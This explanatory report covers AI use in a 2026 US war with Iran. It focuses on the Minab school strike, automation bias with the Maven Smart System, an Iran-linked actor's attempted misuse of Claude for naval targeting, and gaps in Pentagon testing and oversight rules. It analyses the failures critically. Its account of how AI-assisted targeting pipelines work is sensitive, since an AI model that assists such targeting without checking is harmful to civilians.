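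### An Iran-linked user of Claude

An "Iran-nexus threat actor" also used Claude to collect and analyse public data and develop "targeting recommendations" against US naval forces, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) described this as an attempt. The incident is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic said it stopped the activity in every case in the report and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. The company can monitor the public versions of Claude in this way, but not Claude Gov.

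## The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike did more than any other event to make the use of AI in the war a public concern. For more than six months, officials who spoke to reporters mostly blamed old intelligence and human mistakes. Then, in September, Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon investigation had also found too much trust in AI. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published the investigation's findings.

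### A school beside a naval base

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and that its building had once been part of that base. Satellite images show that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Later images show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, blue and pink walls, and no watchtowers. Reuters found that the school had been online for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). According to Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian deaths, the school had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

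The school in Minab taught boys on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, though most reports call it a girls' school. The American campaign began at 9:45 a.m. Iranian time. When the staff heard that war had started, they phoned parents to collect their children, and many parents had half an hour or less before the missiles hit. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while witnesses in Airwars' file put it closer to 11:20.

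Airwars counts at least two missiles that hit the school and the pharmacy next to it, and Iran's education ministry counted three. Weapons specialists identified fragments in photographs as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States uses in this war, but TIME (2026) could not verify the photographs or establish where the fragments were found. A video checked by The New York Times and the research group Bellingcat is stronger evidence. It shows a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school, with smoke already rising from the school's direction. Two sources also told CBS News that Israeli forces were not operating in the area.

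The missiles probably hit the building American officers had aimed at. The damage was typical of a precision strike, and the military's target data listed the school building as a military site. Because the error was in that data, a more accurate missile would still have hit the school.

### How many people died

Iranian officials at first gave death tolls of 168 and at least 175. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had been killed, according to the Reuters report *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 11 March 2026).

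On 9 April, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official death toll from 168 to 156. He counted 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. Seventy-three of the students were boys. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman had said that about 40 percent of the bodies were unidentifiable at first, which probably explains why the early counts were too high.

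Airwars checked the names against independent sources and recorded between 157 and 168 deaths. At least 123 of the dead were children, none older than 13. A UN mission also put the death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). About 157 is therefore the best-supported figure.

Higher death tolls still circulate. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing Iranian state media, reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, 182 people in all. Since 168 was Iran's earlier total for everyone who died, the higher figure probably counts some adults as children and counts teachers twice.

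### The president's denial and the letters from Congress

President Trump said on 7 March that the strike "was done by Iran" and called Iran's weapons inaccurate. Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation. Two days later, Trump suggested that Iran might also have Tomahawks, though no American official has offered evidence that it does. He then said he did not know enough about the strike and would accept the result of the inquiry.

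On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, "including the use of the Maven Smart System", to identify the school as a target, and whether it would investigate the strike as a war crime. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that 46 Senate Democrats had sent a similar request a few days earlier. Reporters had already asked Hegseth's office about AI's role, and it referred them to CENTCOM, which declined to comment during the investigation.

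The lawmakers' question was reasonable but narrow. The Pentagon could truthfully answer that an intelligence agency had identified the site years earlier without revealing whether Maven later presented the site to a planner or whether anyone checked it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the public debate. It argues that asking only whether an AI system mistook a school for a base treats AI as a separate source of error, when AI is part of a larger targeting process and can amplify existing failures in that process.

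### March: old data and human error

Reuters reported on 5 March that American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. The New York Times gave the first detailed explanation on 11 March, based on accounts from people whom investigators had briefed. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the military develop targets, sent CENTCOM data that still classed the school building as a military target, and CENTCOM officers used it to create the coordinates for the strike.

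When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence staff are supposed to verify the target with recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so, or whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information that it failed to pass on. Iran's navy had not been one of that agency's priorities, which may explain why the record was out of date. Reuters confirmed the same day, through two sources of its own, that targeting staff appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence.

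Investigators also considered whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the error. A week before Semafor ran a headline clearing AI of blame, officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that the cause was probably an ordinary human mistake. The newspaper added that Claude does not directly create targets.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They describe how the military checks "deliberate" targets, meaning those it selects in advance. After analysts and lawyers have dealt with the target list, reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It was unclear whether anyone had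 asked for this at Minab.

Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software could have compared the images or found the school's website. This is a good argument that the right tool could have prevented the strike, but a weaker one that the tools CENTCOM used played no part, since Maven was not necessarily looking for schools. Many of his sources were also explaining normal procedure, so their accounts cannot establish what happened when that procedure failed.

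The New York Times compared the strike with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when the CIA gave the military wrong targeting data and three Chinese citizens died. Military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site. This kind of mistake can therefore happen without modern AI, though AI could still have contributed to the 2026 strike.

### What the public knew on 1 May

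When the Pentagon announced its agreements with AI companies, the public evidence suggested that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike and that AI was not the cause. The public knew about the old data and the missed checks, and that CENTCOM had used Maven and Claude widely in the war. Suspicion that AI was connected to those failures was based on how Maven works and the pace of the war's first day. No official had told reporters that AI contributed to the strike.

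The Pentagon had admitted less than its officials had told newspapers. At a House hearing on 30 April, Hegseth said of the strike, "That unfortunate situation remains under investigation," according to Airwars. Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM came closer to an admission on 19 May. He told the same committee that his staff had spent a weekend examining 39 reported incidents of civilian harm and that only Minab "correlated with a US strike". But he did not accept responsibility, and he described the school's location as an active Revolutionary Guard base.

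Some people inside the military may have known much more by then. A general from outside CENTCOM was leading the main investigation, and lawmakers later said he had submitted a first version of his report in April, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. CENTCOM had held it since. If that version contained the criticism of AI that Bloomberg described in September, the Pentagon already had the criticism while it was completing the agreements. This is only a possibility, because the contents of the April version and the names of those who read it are not public.

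### June and July: a lost note and ignored warnings

In June, new reporting suggested that the US government had once known about the school. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site years before the strike and written a note, but that the note did not reach the people choosing targets because the military's systems were not connected. The fullest account is attributed to Bloomberg but comes from a forum post, *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), which copies a story by the Russian state broadcaster RT. According to the post, the analyst found in 2019 that the site was an elementary school and recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. At least two tools for analysts' remarks lacked that link.

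The year and the details of the tool need some caution because of this route. The general point is more secure because The Decoder also reports it. The government had newer information, but the staff preparing strikes could not see it, which answers one of the questions investigators had in March.

Trump kept up his denial that week, saying he had seen "nothing to lead me to believe" that the missile was American, according to the same text. In July, the Associated Press reported that more than 120 days had passed without the administration directly accepting blame (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An American official told the agency that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site.

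In July, CNN cited sources who said that warnings in critical databases had marked intelligence on possible Iranian targets as severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, according to the text carried by the California television station KEYT. They said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to The New Arab's summary, the warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

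The lost note and the ignored warnings are compatible. Officers could have been warned that a record was old without learning that the building was a school, which they would have learned from the analyst's note. But in the March version, officers relied on bad data that they had failed to check, while in CNN's version, commanders had been warned that the data might be bad and decided not to wait.

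CNN's account also complicates any claim that the military trusted its software too much, because in this case the software flagged a possible problem and people overrode it. A commander could still trust a system's list of targets while dismissing its alerts as a nuisance, especially if a large share of the records had alerts.

A full review of the intelligence might have settled some of this, but CNN's sources said the Pentagon never carried one out, an omission they called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control" after Minab. The sources linked the lack of a full review to events a year earlier, when the Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites and press reports on its analysis undermined Trump's description of the results. Hegseth and the White House were angry with the agency's leaders, and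 its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the probe into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

### September: too much trust in AI

The main evidence that AI contributed to the strike is Bloomberg's September report, which the Russian business daily Vedomosti summarised on 20 September. According to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), the internal Pentagon investigation found that the strike resulted from outdated intelligence, satellite imagery that was updated late, and excessive trust in artificial intelligence. Vedomosti is an established newspaper and attributes the finding clearly, but its summary is second-hand, and Bloomberg was describing an unpublished document.

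The three causes are connected. Trusting the software would have done no harm in this case if the intelligence had been current, and staff who trusted it less might have looked for newer images and seen the playground. The investigation as Bloomberg described it is therefore consistent with the March reporting about old data, but it contradicts the officials who had said that new technology was probably not to blame. Trusting a machine too much is also a human error, so Semafor's choice between humans and AI looks too simple.

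"Excessive trust" could refer to several things. Officers may have assumed that Maven had checked the age of its sources, or that a site on its map had already passed a review. Commanders may have counted on AI to catch errors and assigned fewer people to look for them. Each problem would call for a different remedy, and an outsider would need the investigation's text to know which one the phrase refers to.

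In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to keep the report closed until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the source for this account, comes from an openly partisan outlet, so its headline's claim about motive deserves less weight than the delay. On 23 October, the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. An officer's final approval was never really in doubt, and how much the officer knew when giving it matters more.

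### Where AI could have contributed

The most alarming possibility is that AI chose the school. EconoTimes, a minor outlet, says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The claim fits what Maven does and is consistent with everything the newspapers reported in March. Maven could have recommended the site because the Defense Intelligence Agency had already classed it as military, in which case the software turned an existing error into a recommendation. There is no good evidence that an image-recognition model misclassified the playground as a base, or that Claude processed the Minab record.

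It is much more likely that Maven passed on the stale record. Defense One explained in March that Maven's sources include the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. A planner who opened the Minab site in Maven would probably have seen a location, a military label and a list of suitable weapons, and could easily have assumed from this tidy presentation that somebody had verified the site. Psychologists call such deference to a machine's output automation bias, which is perhaps the simplest reading of the phrase "excessive trust".

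A printed list could have carried the same error, but one effect of using Maven was plausibly speed, which can leave reviewers less time for each target. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The evidence about the role of speed at Minab is mixed. CNN's sources confirm that commanders were in a hurry, but they blame the rush to supply targets as the war began, which would have put pressure on planners using any software. The site was fixed and had been on record for years, so the military could have re-examined it during the build-up to the war with only a recent photograph or an internet search. AI may have encouraged commanders to plan for a very large first day, and a shorter target list would have been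 easier to check, but no published source shows that Maven's pace was the reason nobody checked this record.

If speed and outdated records were a general problem, there should be other mistakes like the Minab strike. Cooper's testimony that only one of 39 incidents matched an American strike would be evidence against a general problem, but it is weak evidence because it rests on a review his own staff did over a single weekend. CNN's sources said that several strikes were approved despite the warnings, and the strike on the school was the best known of them.

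### Fewer people to protect civilians

The Pentagon had reduced the staff whose job was to prevent such strikes. During 2025, its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine. The equivalent team at CENTCOM went from ten people to one. The department also stopped developing a database for tracking civilian harm. Zhang (2026) relays these figures from The Intercept in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. The remaining staff at the centre may not investigate the Minab strike.

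Human Rights Watch (2026) described the safeguards that American forces had developed in earlier years. The forces drew on several sources of intelligence, had teams advise on the civilian surroundings of a target, and confirmed that the target was lawful before approving a strike. Such a team would have had a fair chance of noticing a school with a website and a painted playground, but one person covering more than 1,000 targets on the first day had almost no chance.

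It is less clear that AI was the reason for the cuts. According to Zhang's headline, the Pentagon is using AI instead of these staff, but that doesn't explain why they left. Hegseth had made "lethality" his priority, which explains the cuts without reference to AI. The cuts still matter when judging the use of AI, because a commander who relies on automated recommendations needs more independent checking, and CENTCOM had reduced its capacity for that before the war. The loss of staff is among the best documented of the contributing conditions, although no published account proves that the missing people would have caught this error.

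### Crootof's case against blaming AI

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argued in April that the public was asking about the wrong culprit. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In both, she wrote, operators took ambiguous information as confirmation that a target was legitimate. American officials called the first a tragic incident and the second a tragic mistake.

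She argued that such mistakes have known causes and that the Pentagon had been working on them. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. In 2022 the department adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI, and hired about 166 people. She wrote that under Hegseth the department scrapped the policies, eliminated the positions and closed the institutions. She slightly overstated the closures, since nine people remained at the main centre, but she was right that the department cut back this work.

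Crootof wrote that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster and further, and that a human in the loop may defer to the machine. Her example was the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Its combat system had labelled the plane a fighter, and the crew believed the label despite contrary data. But the department decides how to combine people and machines, so it is responsible when the combination fails. Crootof wrote that even if investigators confirmed a role for AI, blaming it "would be a mistake". Doing so would shield the institution, although she does not put it in those words.

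The September finding fits her argument because excessive trust in AI is a failure of training, staffing and procedure, all of which the Pentagon controls. The explanation officials preferred in March, human error, can also protect the institution, because if the error occurred somewhere among the thousands of people who build target lists, no commander has to answer for it and no supplier has to change its product.

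The question of AI cannot be set aside entirely, however, because a department that wants to repair its process has to know whether Maven did not show the age of a record, showed it unclearly, or showed it clearly to people who ignored it. Palantir would have to fix the first two problems, while commanders would have to answer for the third.

Crootof also pointed out that criminal liability for wartime acts requires someone to have acted wilfully, so the victims of an accident may have no remedy. She proposed new ways to compensate them. Whether the Minab strike was such an accident is disputed. The UN mission found grounds to believe that it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. CNN's later report is relevant to the dispute because the strike is harder to describe as a pure accident if commanders knowingly set aside warnings about the intelligence behind it.

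### CENTCOM's changes

CENTCOM responded to the strike partly by using more AI. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the American Jewish news site The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. CENTCOM also added more open-source information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

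These changes amount to an acknowledgement of what the old process lacked. They also support the idea that Maven had been passing on records without checking them, since the upgrades directly address that weakness. Open-source checks would be particularly useful in a case like Minab, where the school's website contradicted the military's database.

Officials told Bloomberg that Maven still cannot correct outdated information in the authoritative databases. If an analyst today found another school on an old base and recorded it in an unconnected tool, the official record would stay wrong. Catching the error would depend on Maven detecting the discrepancy and someone acting on its alert. In the Minab case, according to CNN, commanders had alerts and did not act on them. More alerts could help if they are specific, because "this building appears to be a school" is much harder to dismiss than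 a notice that a file is old. They could also worsen the problem of trust if reviewers start to assume that someone has cleared any target without an alert.

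## The Brennan Center's warnings about military AI

In March 2026, during the Iran war and before the May agreements, Brennan Center researchers Toh and Ayoub warned in *The Business of Military AI* that commanders could become too willing to defer to software. Six months later, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed the Minab strike partly on excessive trust in AI. Toh and Ayoub also questioned how well the software recognises targets and argued that the rules for catching its errors have large gaps. Their case is stronger on the rules, which they could read, than on the software's performance, for which they relied mostly on press reports.

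### What the contracts show

Toh and Ayoub analysed public procurement records and interviewed experts on AI and defence. This is a good way to find out who sells AI to the military and on what terms, but it is less useful for finding out what the software does in a war, because the public databases include little about a contract's purpose and omit classified contracts.

They estimate that AI-related programmes could cost more than $75 billion. The programmes they name add up to about that sum, which is probably how they reached it:

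- $25 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield
- up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets for soldiers
- up to $10 billion for Palantir software for the Army
- about $9 billion for autonomous aircraft
- up to $9 billion for cloud computing

Several of these figures are ceilings, so actual spending may be far lower. According to the report's appendix, the Army had committed only $71 million of the possible $10 billion under its Palantir agreement. Golden Dome also includes much besides AI, but the estimate leaves out secret programmes. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the Pentagon has "allocated" at least $75 billion since 2016, which is a stronger claim than the report makes.

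Toh and Ayoub write that the military has prioritised AI for identifying targets and organising missions. Their main example for targeting is Maven. For missions, they describe a Pentagon plan to connect data from all the armed services. They compare it to Uber, because the software would match forces and weapons to tasks as Uber matches drivers to riders. Palantir already sells a tool that helps decide which forces to send and in what order, and Scale AI, a company that labels training data, won a contract to try out language models in mission planning. Toh and Ayoub also mention Claude's use in the Maduro raid, once with the qualifier "reportedly" and once as fact.

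### How often the software recognised a tank

The report cites accuracy figures for Maven from a 2024 Bloomberg story. In near-perfect conditions, Maven's tools correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. The software's rate dropped to 30 percent in falling snow.

Out of 1,000 tanks in good weather, the software would miss about 400 and the soldiers about 160. In snow, the software would miss about 700. The report gives no figure for soldiers in snow, but they would presumably do worse too.

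The software could still be useful, because the military collects more images than its staff can examine. If soldiers had time for only half the images, they would find about 420 of the 1,000 tanks, while the software would find 600 in the full set. If both searched every image and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 64. In practice they would miss more, because the same camouflage can hide a tank from both. But if the soldiers looked only at objects the software had marked, they would never find the 400 tanks it missed.

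These rates also leave out the error that most endangers civilians, which is labelling an ordinary vehicle as a tank. If there were 100,000 other vehicles in the area and the software mislabelled one in a hundred as tanks, it would mark 1,000 false tanks alongside 600 real ones, so most of its markings would be wrong. Maven had a similar problem in its early days in Somalia, where more than half of its detections were incorrect, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book.

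Toh and Ayoub also cite a 2021 Air Force test in which an experimental system detected missile threats correctly only 25 percent of the time. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the system first performed well with data from a sensor that looked at a slant for a single missile. Its accuracy fell sharply when it then received data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles.

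Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, was more worried that the program reported 90 percent confidence in its answers. Toh and Ayoub explain the change of angle but omit the confidence figure, which would have helped their argument. An analyst who used the confidence score to decide which results to check would have had no warning that most of them were wrong.

### Newer evidence

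The figures for tanks and missiles date from 2021 to 2024, and developers have had time since then to retrain the models. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Manson said that Maven's models were not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. She said the Americans responded by gathering new images and having companies retrain the models overnight. The 30 percent figure may therefore describe a model the military no longer uses.

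No comparable newer figure for Maven seems to be public. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the Pentagon is developing. Models adapted from Maven could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the developers delivered software late and struggled to fit it to different drones. This is weak evidence about Maven itself, because Maven runs in command centres with many data sources and people to check the results.

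Maven's models have very likely improved since 2024. But the Air Force test suggests that a good average score may not hold when the sensor, the weather or the enemy's equipment changes. The most useful figures would be for the software's accuracy in the conditions in Iran, including how often it mistook civilian vehicles for military ones.

### Why these figures say little about a fixed site

Even recognition software that identified every tank correctly would not prevent a strike on a building that someone had listed wrongly in a targeting database. The software identifies what is visible in an image, while the database also records what a place is used for. In Minab, the building was at the location listed in the database, but it had become a school.

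For fixed sites, the share of outdated records matters more than how accurately the software recognises objects. If 1 percent of 1,000 listed sites had changed from military to civilian use, ten records would be wrong however well the software recognised tanks. The real share is not public, but there are reasons to think outdated records were a problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising Los Angeles Times reporting, says that the military's central target database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry, and has a replacement that is years late. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

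Using image software to compare old and new pictures of every listed site would help, but that is a different task from finding tanks, and the published scores don't measure it.

### Automation bias and Lavender

Toh and Ayoub argue that giving a human the power to reject a target may not be a sufficient safeguard. They trace automation bias to a belief that machines are more objective than people. Commanders in combat also have to act quickly on incomplete or contradictory information, which can make this bias worse.

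Toh and Ayoub's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. According to press reports, Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. They warn that such a score may depend on unreliable signs, such as being in a chat group with a suspect or often changing address, which people fleeing a war also do. A second system, Gospel, compares intercepted calls, phone locations and satellite images to help locate suspects.

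The Israeli military says its analysts verify this intelligence against other sources, but media investigations found that they did so unevenly. Some analysts relied on one piece of intelligence from a human source instead of the customary two, and others accepted Lavender's recommendations without corroboration. Underestimates of the number of civilians near a target worsened the consequences of errors.

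This is good evidence that a human approval can involve very little checking, but it is less clear that automation bias was the cause. An analyst might approve a name because the score seems authoritative, or might doubt the score but have no time to investigate. The Brennan Center itself says that Israeli analysts were under immense pressure to approve targets quickly. Training can reduce misplaced trust but not time pressure.

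Lavender is also an imperfect guide to Maven's use in Iran, because most of the reporting there concerns sites and equipment rather than scores for individuals. The report's closer American parallel is SKYNET, an intelligence programme that searched phone records in Pakistan for suspected terrorists. It flagged a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because he often travelled for work to areas where militants were active, and the US government put him on a watch list.

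Kraus relates an anecdote about Maven from Manson's book, in which an American officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The remark does not show that the officer was wrong, since approving obvious detections quickly could be reasonable. A better test would be to plant known errors among the software's recommendations and count how many the analysts catch. If anyone has done this with Maven, the results do not seem to be public.

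The number of experienced analysts also matters, because inexperienced ones have less reason to trust their own judgment when they disagree with the software. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs.

### Desensitisation

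Toh and Ayoub also fear that AI will make killing feel more abstract by turning people into data points and targeting into a procedure. Soldiers who feel detached from the consequences may apply safeguards less carefully.

Toh and Ayoub's evidence comes mainly from drone warfare that predates current AI systems. Pentagon records show that drone operators called an imminent strike "play time" and people running from the aftermath "squirters". Toh and Ayoub say this language coincided with intelligence lapses that led to civilian deaths, but that does not establish that the language or the attitude behind it caused the lapses. Soldiers also used dehumanising language long before drones.

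According to Kraus, several people with military experience told Manson they suspected that fighting through screens and algorithms had this effect. The concern is plausible, but it has less evidence behind it than the other dangers in the report. Kraus also raises the possibility that leaders will order more strikes simply because each one takes less work, regardless of anyone's feelings.

### Secrecy and proprietary software

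The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has called military AI a "double black box" because national security agencies, which already keep secrets, are using software that is hard to explain. Toh and Ayoub say commercial ownership adds a third layer. A vendor may refuse to disclose how its product works, and public records laws exempt trade secrets.

The way the Pentagon buys AI makes this worse. It increasingly uses "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that avoid many of the usual rules on pricing and competition. Spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were of this type. About half of all such agreements go to groups of companies that bid together, and the public often cannot tell which member received the money.

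Secrecy can also leave the Pentagon poorly informed. In 2022, its Defense Innovation Unit, which works with technology companies, reviewed vendors' answers to its questions about responsible AI. It found that vendors tended to omit even basic details about how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check. In September 2025, an Army memo warned of "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others, because the Army couldn't control what users saw or did. The Army says it fixed the problems immediately. The episode supports Toh and Ayoub's view of the risk, but it also shows that an internal review could find the fault.

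Toh and Ayoub are also concerned about vendors evaluating their own industry's products. The Pentagon hired Scale AI, which supplies it with language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Industry leaders have asked the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this to the self-regulation that American aviation authorities allowed Boeing before two fatal crashes.

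### Gaps in the rules

The two most important sets of rules, which Toh and Ayoub describe as they stood in March 2026, are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and National Security Memorandum 25. The directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The memorandum, which President Biden issued in 2024, covers most other uses of AI in national security. The memorandum seems to apply when software only identifies targets, but the directive applies when the same system also carries out the strike.

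The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before the military fields it, and to check that its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". Toh and Ayoub point out several weaknesses:

- It does not say when a weapon leaves so little room for human judgment that it would be unlawful.
- Officials can skip the review for an "urgent military need", which the directive does not define.
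- The 2012 version said testing must "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimise failures. The 2023 version asks only for "sufficient confidence".
- It does not say who is responsible if a weapon unlawfully harms civilians.

The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed the senior review. In 2023, it declined to say whether that was still true. Since 2025, Congress has required the Pentagon to report waivers to the defence committees, but the requirement does not limit the waivers.

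The memorandum is more relevant to what the military reportedly did with Maven and Claude. It requires agencies to assess and test "high-impact" uses of AI, such as classifying someone as a terrorist, and to train the people who use the systems. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements if they would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver lasts a year, and the officer can renew it indefinitely. Agencies must keep a list of high-impact uses but do not have to show it to Congress. In March, the Trump administration was still considering how to revise the memorandum.

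A wartime commander could easily argue that a lengthy test would impede critical operations, so the waiver offers the least protection when mistakes are most likely to kill people. There is no public evidence that anyone used a waiver for the Iran campaign, but under these rules the public might not know if someone had.

Testing rules also need staff to carry them out. Hegseth halved the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major weapons, and ended its contractor support. The office oversees 268 systems. Toh and Ayoub expect the cuts to make vendors' claims harder to verify. That seems right, although they do not name an AI system that went untested because of the cuts.

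The Brennan Center cites the Army's augmented-reality headset as an example of why realistic tests matter. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. The next year, a congressman revealed that most soldiers had reported at least one physical impairment from wearing it. By then, the programme had cost about $1.5 billion.

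### What Toh and Ayoub recommend

Toh and Ayoub recommend that the White House allow waivers only for specific and serious security concerns, for at most a year, and with a plan for meeting the requirements afterwards. They also want agencies to publish unclassified summaries of high-impact systems.

The Brennan Center asks the Pentagon to expand its testing office instead of cutting it, and to negotiate enough rights to a vendor's data to audit the product. Those rights would be especially useful for commercial language models, because without them the Pentagon can test a model's answers but may not be able to work out why it fails.

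The Brennan Center's proposals for Congress go much further. It recommends that Congress write the memorandum's safeguards into law, identify kinds of autonomous weapons to prohibit, and limit the "urgent military need" exception to real emergencies. It also recommends that Congress restrict government purchases of Americans' personal data and hire its own technical experts. Its proposals on contract prices and campaign finance are less directly related to battlefield safety.

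None of this would directly update an old record in a target database, but better testing could still help if it covered the whole process. For example, a tester could enter a known school under an old military label and see whether the software or the staff noticed. Testing only the image recognition would miss that failure.

### How the Associated Press cited the report

In its 1 May story on the Pentagon's agreements, AP cited a March report from the Brennan Center as its source for saying that AI can help the military find and strike targets faster, maintain weapons and organise supplies. A reader who knew nothing else about the report could take it for an endorsement of military AI.

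Toh and Ayoub were more cautious. They wrote that military leaders "have credited" Maven with faster targeting and that AI "may also prove useful" for maintenance and supplies, then immediately warned that many claims about the technology's effectiveness "remain untested". In fairness to AP, they also called AI a "compelling tool" for speeding up battlefield decisions, without attributing that view to anyone else.

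AP also mentioned fears about privacy and about machines choosing targets, but it connected them to Anthropic rather than to the report. As a result, the warnings appeared to come from a company in a legal fight with the Pentagon rather than from the independent institute cited for the benefits. The story omitted the recognition failures, the waivers and the cuts to testing. Many newspapers print AP stories, so some readers may have seen only this account of the report.

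### The case for wider use

Supporters of military AI argue that people already make terrible mistakes without it. Kraus reports that after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, a member of the Maven team wrote that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Nobody can verify this, and it assumes the software would have noticed something the operators missed. But it is reasonable to judge the software against human analysts, who missed 16 percent of the tanks even in Bloomberg's figures.

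Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2026, make a more detailed case. They examine two planning jobs, which are supplying artillery units with ammunition and scheduling air strikes. The air-planning cycle normally takes 72 hours, during which staff choose targets, match them to weapons and aircraft, arrange crews and refuelling, and write the orders. Staff do much of the early work in Excel and PowerPoint, and headquarters often have different versions of the same file.

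These old methods can also lead to civilian deaths. If new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, someone working from an outdated spreadsheet may still plan to bomb it. A shared system could show everyone the change at once. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also think software could assign aircraft to missions in minutes, much as delivery companies assign parcels to vans. With human review, this step might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18.

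The systems they propose do not exist yet, so these gains are estimates. The main obstacle is data. To assign a pilot to a mission, for instance, the software needs information on whether that pilot is qualified to fire the chosen missile, which often only the squadron has. They do not expect AI to choose weapons and plan individual missions reliably without experienced people.

In a 2025 Air Force exercise, AI tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

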